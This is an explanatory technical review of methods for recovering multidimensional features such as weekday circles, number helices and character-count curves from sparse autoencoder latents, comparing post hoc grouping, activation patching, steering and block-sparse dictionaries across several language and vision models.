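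Even with perfect couplings, on/off values lose information needed to tell one feature from two. Suppose four latents represent north, south, east and west, and are active only on place names. If latitude and longitude are independent and balanced, "north" and "east" are active together on a quarter of place names. If the four latents instead represent a single circular feature, with one latent for each direction along each axis, two latents on different axes are also active together on a quarter of the inputs. The on/off patterns are identical, so the Ising couplings are the same in both cases. Engels and colleagues included separability in their definition to exclude features that often occur together without describing the same object.

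Activation strengths distinguish the two cases. On a circle of fixed radius, a strong activation on one axis forces a weak one on the other, whereas a place can be both far north and far east. The separability index uses these strengths, so a group of features found by when they are active must still pass that test, or a similar one, before anyone can call it an irreducible feature.

### Shared latents, TopK and cost

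The Louvain algorithm puts each latent into exactly one community, but a latent may serve several manifolds. For example, a latent for numbers ending in 7 could be useful for years, ages and temperatures. Placing it in the group for years leaves gaps in the groups for ages and temperatures, and its couplings may be strong enough to merge all three. Bhalla and colleagues say that such latents make the signal less clear. They also expect clear communities when a dictionary captures or shatters its manifolds but not when it dilutes them, and they place real dictionaries in the dilution regime. In that regime, they rely on the spectral-gap check to pick out the usable groups.

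TopK autoencoders cause a further problem. If exactly k latents are active on every input, the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs is constant. Adding the same amount to every coupling then leaves the probabilities of all permitted patterns unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine whether a coupling is positive or negative. The pseudo-likelihood is also biased towards exclusion, because the states of all latents but one determine the last, and the model can fit this dependence by making every coupling slightly negative. The penalty on large couplings limits this effect but doesn't remove its cause. The theorem linking a zero coupling to independence doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that every on/off pattern is possible.

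This affects the synthetic experiments, which used TopK, more than the search in Llama. The Llama search used BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. Storing a coupling for each pair is easy, but fitting the couplings requires predicting every latent from all the others across a large sample of text. Computing cosine similarities, by comparison, takes a single matrix multiplication. Goodfire's introduction to a later method mentions the extra computation as a drawback of this kind of regrouping.

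The amount of text can limit this analysis more than computation does. Mutual exclusion between latents can be detected only if they would otherwise sometimes be active together. Bhalla and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 500 million tokens. In that much text, two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be active together about five times. For rarer latents, never being active together is only weak evidence that they exclude each other.

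It is much easier to show that two latents exclude each other when the dictionary also has a general latent for the whole feature. The largest dictionary in the GPT-2 calendar study had such latents for weekdays. Among tokens that activate a general weekday latent, the Monday and Tuesday latents would coincide about once in 49 if they were independent, so a few hundred such tokens are enough to show that they exclude each other. The Ising model can use this because it takes the general latent into account, but this doesn't help when all of a feature's latents are narrow.

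Bhalla and colleagues conclude that recovering manifolds after training is possible but unreliable, and call it "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire also doubts that processing the directions of an existing autoencoder is the most efficient approach. It is developing architectures designed to find manifolds.

### Using direction and activity together

For existing dictionaries, the two kinds of evidence can be combined. Engels and colleagues proposed linking latents by the larger of their cosine similarity and their Jaccard similarity. They expected this to be a large improvement but did not test it. Cosine similarity might then link the latent for "one" that Clarke and colleagues missed to the other number words, and Jaccard similarity could link perpendicular latents for the same circle that are active on the same tokens.

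The scales of the two measures would need adjusting first. Suppose four latents cover a circle, one for each direction along each axis. Two perpendicular latents would have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3, so the threshold of 0.5 from the Mistral 7B search would still separate them. Lowering the threshold for both measures would add many more accidental links between latents with similar directions.

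The combination would also miss latents that are perpendicular and never active together, which can happen when a TopK autoencoder covers a circle with four latents and only one can be active at a time. Replacing the Jaccard similarity with a rescaled absolute coupling would catch these latents if they are active often enough for their mutual exclusion to be detectable.

Decoder directions can also help check groups formed by activity. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder vectors tend to co-occur more, so the two measures partly overlap. But the number of dimensions that a group's decoder vectors span can help distinguish latents that share a topic from latents that represent a manifold. Twelve latents that are active in the same legal documents probably span about twelve dimensions, far more than twelve month latents on a ring. The check works only for features with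 many more latents than dimensions. Two latents that capture a circle span two dimensions, just as two unrelated latents would.

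## Interventions that test whether the model uses the recovered subspace

The separability and mixture indices don't measure whether the model uses a feature, so a feature can count as irreducible without affecting the model's answers. GPT-2 has rings for weekdays and months, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12.

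Individual latents have the same problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of autoencoders trained on a small artificial model, notes that a decoder vector can match a true feature's direction even if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. The audit therefore sets a latent to zero when only its feature is active, or forces it on when the feature is absent, and compares the change in that feature's output with the change in all the others. Such interventions can show that later computation depends on a direction or subspace, which measuring activations alone cannot do.

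### How to patch a circle

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Thursday is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces an activation vector with the corresponding one from the second. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the substituted vector encoded the starting day.

Engels and colleagues wanted to know whether a position on a circle would be enough, so they replaced much less than the whole vector:

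1. Take the activation vectors at the day's token in all the prompts, at one layer, and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to the day's ideal position, (cos θ, sin θ). This map is the circular probe.
3. Pick a different day and compute its ideal position.
4. Convert that position back into an activation vector, using the shortest vector that the probe would read as that position.
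5. Set everything else in the activation vector to its average over all prompts, and let the model finish.

In symbols, the new activation vector is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(α′) − P W x̄),

where x̄ is the average vector, W extracts the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse and α′ is the new day. (The paper's formula subtracts x̄ itself in the brackets, which has too many entries, so this version is presumably what it means.)

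Step 5 removes any other information about the original day at that token, which the model might otherwise use. It leaves the number of days to add intact, because that number has its own token earlier in the prompt. The patch uses only the label from the second prompt, so a successful patch means that the later layers can use an idealised circle in place of the real activation.

Engels and colleagues score each patch by a difference in logits, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The score is the logit of the original answer, here Wednesday, minus the logit of the target answer, Saturday. A negative score means the patch succeeded, and a score of −1 means the target is about 2.7 times as likely as the original. Every pair of days occurs in both directions, so a patch that only erased the day would score about zero on average.

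### The weekday and month problems

The prompts combine each day of the week with durations of one to seven days, and each month with durations of one to twelve months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models had only trivial accuracy on the same sums written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

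In the full list of answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays are exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. A model that moves around a ring and stops slightly short would make such mistakes, but so would one that counts the starting day as the first, and Mistral got all seven of the "seven days from" problems wrong.

Each weekday problem had six alternative days and each month problem had eleven alternative months, which gave 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches per layer and method. In the early layers of both models, patching the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector, especially for weekdays. Patching the circle stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt, so later changes at the day's own token come too late to affect the answer.

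Patching the circle also usually worked better than copying the top five principal components from the other prompt. This comparison favours the circle, because the circular patch averaged out the rest of the vector, while the five-component patch left it unchanged, including any remaining trace of the original day. A fairer baseline would average out the rest too. The comparison with the whole vector is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

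Engels and colleagues then moved the activation to positions that no real day occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's preferred answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which is good evidence that the model uses both coordinates. If it had used only one, the regions for different answers would have been parallel stripes.

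The shift of "very early" and "very late" days towards their neighbours on the circle is weaker evidence that the model uses the circle, because Engels and colleagues plotted these points but did not intervene on them. The points also come from layer 30 of Mistral's 32 layers, long after the layers where patching the day's token affects the weekday problems.

The model also seems to represent its answer on a circle, although PCA alone did not reveal it. Engels and colleagues took the layer 25 activations on the last token and subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone. The first two principal components of the remainder formed a clear circle, with the answers in order around it. A search limited to the top components can therefore miss a circle that other features obscure.

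### The plane found through the dictionary

The circular probe learns its plane from prompts with known days, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses a plane recovered by a sparse autoencoder. To test this, Engels and colleagues used the weekday cluster they had found by comparing decoder vectors at layer 8 of Mistral. They projected the activations from the weekday problems onto the plane of the cluster's second and third principal components, where the activations formed a circle. They then fitted a circular probe inside this plane and repeated the patching. The labels still determined how the days were arranged within the plane but didn't affect the choice of plane.

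| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Patched at layer 8 | Patched at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the top five components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Fitted within the dictionary's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the dictionary's plane had 78% of the fitted probe's effect. In typical odds, the dictionary's plane made the target answer about 7 times as likely as the original answer, compared with about 13 times for the fitted probe. This result is the most direct evidence that grouping latents can recover a plane the model uses.

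The second column is more surprising. Engels and colleagues used the same two probes two layers earlier, without refitting them. The fitted probe did no better there than erasing the day, while the dictionary's plane still worked well. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a feature that an early layer writes can stay in much the same directions for several layers, and a plane that holds it should work at neighbouring layers. The fitted probe is trained only to predict the day on 49 prompts at one layer, so it can rely partly on directions that happen to correlate with the day there. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "more robust" feature than the probe did.

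The difference may have causes other than sparsity. The fitted probe can overfit more easily because it has ten adjustable parameters, while the probe in the dictionary's plane has four. The dictionary also learned from more than a billion tokens of varied text. To test whether sparsity helped, one could run PCA on weekday tokens from the same text, fit a probe in the best plane and transfer it to layer 6 as well. If it transferred equally well, the data would explain the result rather than sparsity.

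Patching the plane worked slightly better at layer 6 than at layer 8, the layer the plane came from. This is likely because the model had fewer layers before the patch in which to copy the original day to other tokens. The experiment tests only one hand-picked plane in one model, so its success is weak evidence about the many clusters that Engels and colleagues could not interpret.

### Steering along a curve

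Later studies moved activations gradually instead of replacing one value with another. Dalili and Mahdavi moved them around the day and month rings in Mistral 7B, which changed its calendar predictions. Moving activations along a curve for age made the model favour "senior" over "child".

Bhalla and colleagues intervened on representations of colours, temperature, years, age and weekdays at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, sorted the inputs into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the positions in each bin. They then moved in small steps from one average to the next, adding each displacement to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range. For temperature, the prompt continued with "which is", and they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". These probabilities changed smoothly and in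 the expected order.

This extends the evidence to concepts other than the calendar, but it doesn't test a dictionary. The averages came from labelled inputs and the subspace came from PCA, so no group of latents was used. Because the subspace keeps 90% of the variance, the displacement may also include anything else that varies with temperature in those prompts.

Moving between neighbouring averages keeps the activation close to the curve, but a straight line between distant points can take it far off. On the ideal weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where the day is barely defined. Raising a single latent can also move the activation off the curve. Adding a full-strength Tuesday vector to Monday's produces a point halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Bhalla and colleagues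 suggest this may be why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve. The researchers steered a language model between predictions with the same spread but different means, from 300 to 700. Straight-line steering pushed the predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

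Such a comparison still starts from a curve that the researcher has fitted to the activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curve and observes the outputs. It also works in reverse, searching for changes to the activations that produce a desired sequence of outputs and then checking whether these changes follow the curve. This second test is harder to pass because the search can leave the curve if another route works better.

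### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) works out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a multidimensional feature to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

The analysis began with a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these latents responded to the number of characters so far, each over its own range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the count grew, and two latents were active at once for most counts.

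Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. The latents and the curve therefore describe the same variable, but the curve describes it more simply. The researchers call the extra effort of working with many latents a "complexity tax".

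A probe along a single direction could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Someone relying on that probe alone would have concluded that the count was one-dimensional.

To test the six-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the leading components of the averages. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They then took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions only, replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. They warn that such a subspace may also contain unrelated features in superposition, but consider this less of a concern here because the count is active on almost every token.

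Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the model needs more than one dimension. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the current count with the line width. In the activations, the directions for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head rotates the curves for count and width so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly just before the end of the line, whatever the width. If each variable had only one dimension, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at a particular distance from the end.

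They also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which separates sections in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the ordinary prompt drew the heads' attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

The study is a limited test of post hoc grouping because the six-dimensional subspace came from averages labelled by count, not from the latents' decoder vectors. The researchers did find the variable through the latents, after an earlier attempt with probes failed because they did not know what to look for. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the analysis on open models and also finds latents that each respond to a limited range of positions. The automatic descriptions of these latents often omitted their role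 in counting, so a search based on descriptions would probably have missed them.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the representation of a number a as a combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

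With one period this is an ordinary helix, and with four it is a line combined with four circles. The circle with T = 10, for example, represents the last digit.

In their patching experiments, they started from a prompt with a different first number, inserted a version of the correct number's activation, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. A larger positive number is better, which is the opposite of the sign used by Engels and colleagues. The table shows each method's result at its best layer in GPT-J.

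| Task | Whole vector | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole vector, more than the same number of principal components did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But on three other tasks the helix did worse than the principal components, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation may contain structure that the helix misses.

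They propose that the models add by rotating the circles, using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

This calculation needs both coordinates of each number, which supports treating each circle as a unit but not treating the four circles as one object. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles' directions are mostly perpendicular, and over the numbers 0 to 99, a number's remainder after division by 2 is statistically independent of its remainder after division by 5. The helix subspace therefore passes the patching test for addition but probably splits into smaller parts.

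### Moving one part at a time

Successful patching shows that a subspace contains enough information to control an answer, but two separate features would pass the same test if they were patched together. For example, near its last layers, the line-breaking model represents the characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. These are separate features, even though the model needs both to decide whether to break the line. A linear boundary between their combinations predicts line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

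The sweep over radius and angle doesn't settle the matter for weekdays either. If the number of days to add is fixed, an ideal circular representation gives each possible answer a logit proportional to

x cos φ + y sin φ,

where x and y are the coordinates in the plane and φ depends on the answer and the duration. This is already a sum of one contribution from x and another from y, so two separately processed features could produce the same map of answers. They could even be meaningful. On the ideal circle, one axis runs from Wednesday to the weekend, and the perpendicular axis separates the start of the working week from its end.

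Varying the number of days added would distinguish the two cases. Adding days on a circle means rotating, so the effect of a given coordinate must rotate too. A small push towards Monday should move the answer towards Tuesday when the prompt adds one day and towards Wednesday when it adds two. If the model processes two features separately, there should be a pair of axes where a push along either one moves the answer along a line that doesn't change with the number of days.

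An experiment on the dictionary's plane could go as follows:

1. Choose two perpendicular axes in the plane.
2. Move the activation slightly along one axis, leaving the other coordinate and the rest of the vector unchanged.
3. Record the change in the logits of all seven days, and add up the days' ideal positions weighted by these changes. The result is an arrow that shows which way the answer moved.
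4. Repeat for durations of one to four days, where Mistral gets all but two of the 28 problems right.
5. Repeat for the other axis, and then for axes at other angles.

If the plane is irreducible for this task, the arrow should turn by about 51 degrees for each added day, whichever axes the researcher chooses. If the plane splits, two axes should have arrows that stay on fixed lines. This test avoids the flaw in Engels and colleagues' computational definition, which requires each part to determine the whole answer by itself. Small changes to the activation also keep it close to real data, whereas swapping a whole coordinate can move it far away. For example, Monday's activation with Wednesday's sine coordinate lies 1.4 times as far from the centre as any real day, at an angle closest to Tuesday.

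The number helix would make a good control because it should split into separate parts for a number's last digit and its approximate size. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes finding such parts by varying one factor while holding the others fixed, centring the activations and running PCA on them. For numbers, this would mean varying the tens digit with the last digit fixed, and then the reverse. If one then combined the last digit of 47 with the approximate size of 58, a model that handles these parts separately should add as if the number were 57.

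The same experiment needs a task with known answers, so it is harder to run on a group of latents that nobody can interpret. Most successful interventions concern calendar terms, numbers and other ordered quantities that the researchers chose in advance or recognised from a plot. When Levinson steered with groups that did not come from a known concept, random groups did about as well as most of them.

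## Comparison with dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Post hoc grouping tries to reassemble features that an autoencoder has already split. The alternative is to fix the groups before training, so that the dictionary learns small subspaces, or blocks, instead of single directions. If blocks recover a shape that post hoc grouping misses, the model probably represents the shape and the grouping method failed to find it.

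### How blocks work

A block-sparse dictionary has G blocks of b decoder vectors each. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes b numbers for every block,

z_g = W_g x + c_g,

and the decoder uses only the blocks whose numbers have the largest norm:

x̂ = Σ D_g z_g, summed over the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖.

The columns of D_g are the block's decoder vectors. Sparsity applies to blocks, so only k blocks are active at once, but all b activations in an active block can be nonzero. With b = 1, this is a TopK autoencoder that also allows negative activations.

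One block of size 2 can hold the ideal weekday circle as z = (cos θ, sin θ). The norm of z is 1 on every day, so all seven days are treated alike in selection and splitting the circle among several blocks has no benefit. This works only if the coordinates can be negative, so most of these dictionaries omit the ReLU. The individual coordinates have no meaning on their own, because rotating a block's axes changes neither the norms nor the reconstruction. Researchers therefore use PCA to display what a block contains.

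*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls these dictionaries block-sparse featurizers and compares three versions. The vanilla version uses the formula above. The Grassmannian version also makes the decoder vectors in each block perpendicular to each other and reuses them in the encoder. The group lasso version replaces the fixed number of blocks with a penalty on the sum of their norms. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) is a similar method for language models that adds a penalty to shrink directions a block doesn't need.

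Two other designs go beyond single directions without using blocks in this way. A mixture of factor analysers assigns each activation vector to one low-dimensional region instead of representing it as a sum of parts from several regions, so it recovered planted sums of shapes poorly when Fel and colleagues tested it. Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, decompose activations into quadratic functions, and a single function can respond equally to every point on a circle.

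### Blocks against grouped latents

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) compared blocks directly with post hoc grouping. They planted 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, helices and Swiss rolls. Each of the 300,000 inputs was a sum of four features. The features' dimensions add up to nearly twice the dimension of the space, so they are in superposition, unlike the 48 shapes that Bhalla and colleagues used.

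The block dictionary was Grassmannian, with 256 blocks of size 3 and four active at a time. The ordinary SAE had the same number of parameters. Two methods then grouped the SAE's latents by their activity. One used partial correlations, which remove indirect relationships much as the Ising method does. For each feature, Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the unit whose activity best matched the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that unit reconstructed.

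| Unit | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group found by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Group found by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The first row is a weak baseline. If the SAE's activations are non-negative, one latent can explain at most half the variance of a centred line segment and a quarter of the variance of a circle, so an average of about 0.37 is close to the best one could expect. The two groupings are stronger baselines, and with independent features they close much of the gap to the blocks. When certain features tend to occur together, grouping by activity merges some that are separate, and ValuePCA loses most of its advantage over single latents, while the blocks are unaffected. Real text has many such correlations, so the second column is more relevant.

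However, the test suits blocks unusually well. The block size equals the largest feature dimension, the number of active blocks equals the number of features in each input, and there are two blocks per feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram describe this as the perfect setting for the method. They didn't test grouping by decoder direction, which correlated activity would not distort in the same way.

Fel and colleagues ran a very similar experiment and got scores between 0.93 and 0.97 for blocks, higher than 0.77, and 0.53 for an SAE. The higher block scores may be partly because they reported each method at its best settings. They let the SAE use as many latents as the feature has dimensions, but chose the best-fitting latents instead of grouping them. This has the same weakness as the restricted R², so the 0.53 doesn't show how well a good grouping would have done.

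### Blocks also split features

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries on the same data with different random starts. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus. The remaining shapes, including circles, were captured by one block in some runs and split across blocks in others. In each run, a feature either reached a score of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to reach it even with eight. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run.

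Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't stop the splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active instead of four, no feature stayed in one block. This is a serious problem for real models, where nobody knows how many features an input contains and the number surely varies.

The two halves of a split feature usually lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces overlapped more for a while before moving apart. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces their differences. They say they don't fully understand the separation, because perpendicular halves reconstruct a feature best when both are active, and the limit of four active blocks discourages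 that.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects blocks:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Skip any block whose subspace overlaps with that of an already accepted block by more than 0.1, and record a win for the accepted one.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently.
4. Stop once k blocks have been accepted.

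The rule starts after about 16 passes through the data, when the blocks have begun to specialise. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole feature, and their overlap rises until one permanently takes over the feature. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered features rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds by watching pairs whose true features they knew, and they don't report testing the rule on a real model. In a real model, two separate features might overlap by more than 0.1 because the model has limited space to represent them.

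Splitting does occur in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained blocks on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most of the features they examined were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, addressed this by using labelled photographs to train particular blocks to respond to particular kinds of object. For kinds of object left out of this guidance, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops that contained them, up from 59% with a simpler way of using the labels. The gain is modest and depends on labels, which aren't available in a search for unknown features.

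A block dictionary may therefore also need its blocks grouped after training. Grouping by direction would miss two halves of a feature that are nearly perpendicular, just as it misses perpendicular latents that cover one circle. Grouping by activity is more likely to work, because the halves are active together more often than chance would predict.

### Curves and concept sizes in vision models

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the clearest example of blocks revealing something that separate latents had not. Fel and colleagues found one block of size 16 that stays active at all orientations, rather than a separate latent for each range. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed path. They split this path into three circles, which wind once, twice and three times per turn and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. When they applied the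 same method to a circle that winds only once, with and without added noise, the second and third circles accounted for almost none of the variance, so those two are unlikely to be artefacts of the method.

The path therefore spans at least six dimensions, so two latents could not reconstruct it. It also looks like one feature rather than three, because the angle on the first circle determines the angles on the other two. But the test images varied only in controlled ways, so the block might contain something else when the network processes photographs. No one tried to group the SAE's curve latents and recover the same path from them.

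Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries on DINOv3 by description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. The total covers which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks reduce the bits needed for the first part, since identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, whereas identifying 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and the best block size was between 2 and 4. In these comparisons, the SAE had as many latents as the other dictionary had blocks, and so fewer decoder vectors. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between 1 and 3, where 1 is the SAE itself. Fel and colleagues are confident in the direction of the effect but not in any exact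 optimum.

They also measured how many dimensions each block uses, mainly using the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction of greatest variance. It averaged between two and four, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, so they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are typically two- to four-dimensional.

That conclusion depends on the measure. The stable rank is low whenever one axis dominates, however many smaller axes there are. The curve block, for example, needs six dimensions to reach 89% of the variance, but its stable rank would be about 3.4 if each circle's variance is shared equally between its two axes. The effective rank gives the smaller axes more weight, and by that measure vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16 use about ten dimensions. "Two to four" therefore fairly describes the dominant variation in a concept, but not the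 whole space the concept takes up.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean stable rank of about 5.3 for blocks of size 16 in a model that controls robots. It also tests whether changing a few units makes the robot reach for a different object. In the test on visual representations, about 20 blocks of size 3 (about 60 directions) reproduced 85% of the effect of patching the activations, while only 36 single latents reproduced 97%. Blocks did slightly better in the tests on object words and on the planned movement.

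### Months in one block

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language, but Dalili and Mahdavi found more encouraging evidence in Mistral 7B. They trained 4,096 blocks of size 8, and the average positions of the twelve months within a single block form a complete ring in calendar order. Months still involved more than one block. Of the eight blocks selected for responding to month names, two accounted for 67% of the activity.

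Removing the main month block's subspace from the activations reduced the probability that Mistral repeated a month name from 86% to 41%. Doing the same for weekdays reduced it from 90% to 45%. Removing other blocks or random subspaces had almost no effect. The model therefore uses these blocks, but the remaining probabilities suggest that some of the information lies elsewhere. This intervention removes everything in the block, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the position on the ring.

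The baselines are better matched in the GPT-2 experiments, where all dictionaries had 24,576 decoder vectors and a target of 120 active coordinates. For SASA, this meant 20 active blocks of size 6. The table compares SASA with the best of three ordinary SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
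| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption is much lower with blocks. For concept families such as weekdays and countries, part of the difference comes from the scoring, which treats a block of six directions as one unit but counts each latent separately. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores single coordinates for every method. SASA's advantage on that test depends on the setting. For example, one of the ordinary SAEs had slightly lower mean absorption with 60 active coordinates.

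The test most relevant to splitting is identifying a family member, for example whether a simple classifier can tell which day it is from the coordinates of a block that detects weekdays. The ordinary SAEs could use up to six latents, but each had to be active on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes latents that respond to only one day, such as Tuesday, so the result doesn't show that blocks beat a properly grouped set of single-day latents that together cover the week.

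Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions loses 1.3% of the benefit on the scale used, which is small but about four times the 0.3% lost with the best SAE. In Mistral, SASA reconstructed slightly better than the SAE it was compared with, but that SAE was the older published dictionary from Engels and colleagues, not one trained to match SASA.

### Negative results on group autoencoders

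*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes an earlier, less successful attempt. A member of the team that found the weekday circle spent about three months with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann trying to build an autoencoder that would find multidimensional features without clustering. They divided the latents into pairs and penalised the sum of the pairs' norms, so the penalty for two latents activating together was smaller if they were in the same pair.

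On synthetic data with 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, both latents in a pair at first learned the same direction. An extra penalty made them perpendicular, but several pairs still shared each ellipse's plane, and the team never solved this. Non-negative activations probably contributed, because they mean a centred circle needs at least two pairs, and further pairs lower the penalty. A single block that allows negative activations avoids this. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for all their versions.

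In GPT-2, paired latents often had related meanings, and the dictionary of pairs reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary ReLU SAE. Many paired latents responded to several neighbouring months, whereas ordinary latents mostly responded to one. But both kinds of dictionary needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes, and the planes of individual pairs showed little interesting structure. The author thinks clustering an ordinary SAE's latents would probably have found the same examples.

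The author's other doubts are harder to resolve with a better architecture. A group of related latents may be one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that occur together, and too few circles are known to measure success. A latent might also belong to several shapes, which fixed groups don't allow. Clustering and Matryoshka SAEs are also strong baselines. Dalili and Mahdavi have since beaten a Matryoshka SAE on absorption with SASA, but didn't compare it with clustering. The only direct comparison of blocks with post hoc grouping is still the one on planted shapes.

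### What a full block can contain

A fixed block size b assumes that every feature fits into b dimensions. A larger feature has to be split across blocks, and a block that holds a smaller feature has room for others. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of size 3 that each held up to three separate line segments. They tried mixing blocks of sizes 1, 2 and 3, but the selection favored larger blocks because their norms were larger, and correcting for size made it favor the smallest ones. A good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training didn't find it. Features were assigned to blocks of the wrong size early on and stayed there. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a similar failure, in which training could not repair groups after the team shuffled them.

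A block with three segments can use every dimension and still have reducible contents, because it holds three one-dimensional features. If the segments have equal variance, the block's stable rank is 3, the maximum. But each segment is present in only one input out of 32, so about 97% of the points lie on one of three lines. A plane through two of these lines contains about two thirds of the points, which gives a mixture index of at least 0.66.

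SASA's GPT-2 dictionary may contain a similar case. One of its blocks responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Since a token is rarely two of these at once, the block could be a mixture of several calendar features. Dalili and Mahdavi show the months on a circle inside this block, but they fitted the projection to calendar order. With twelve months and six coordinates, such a fit would explain about half the variance even if the months were positioned at random.

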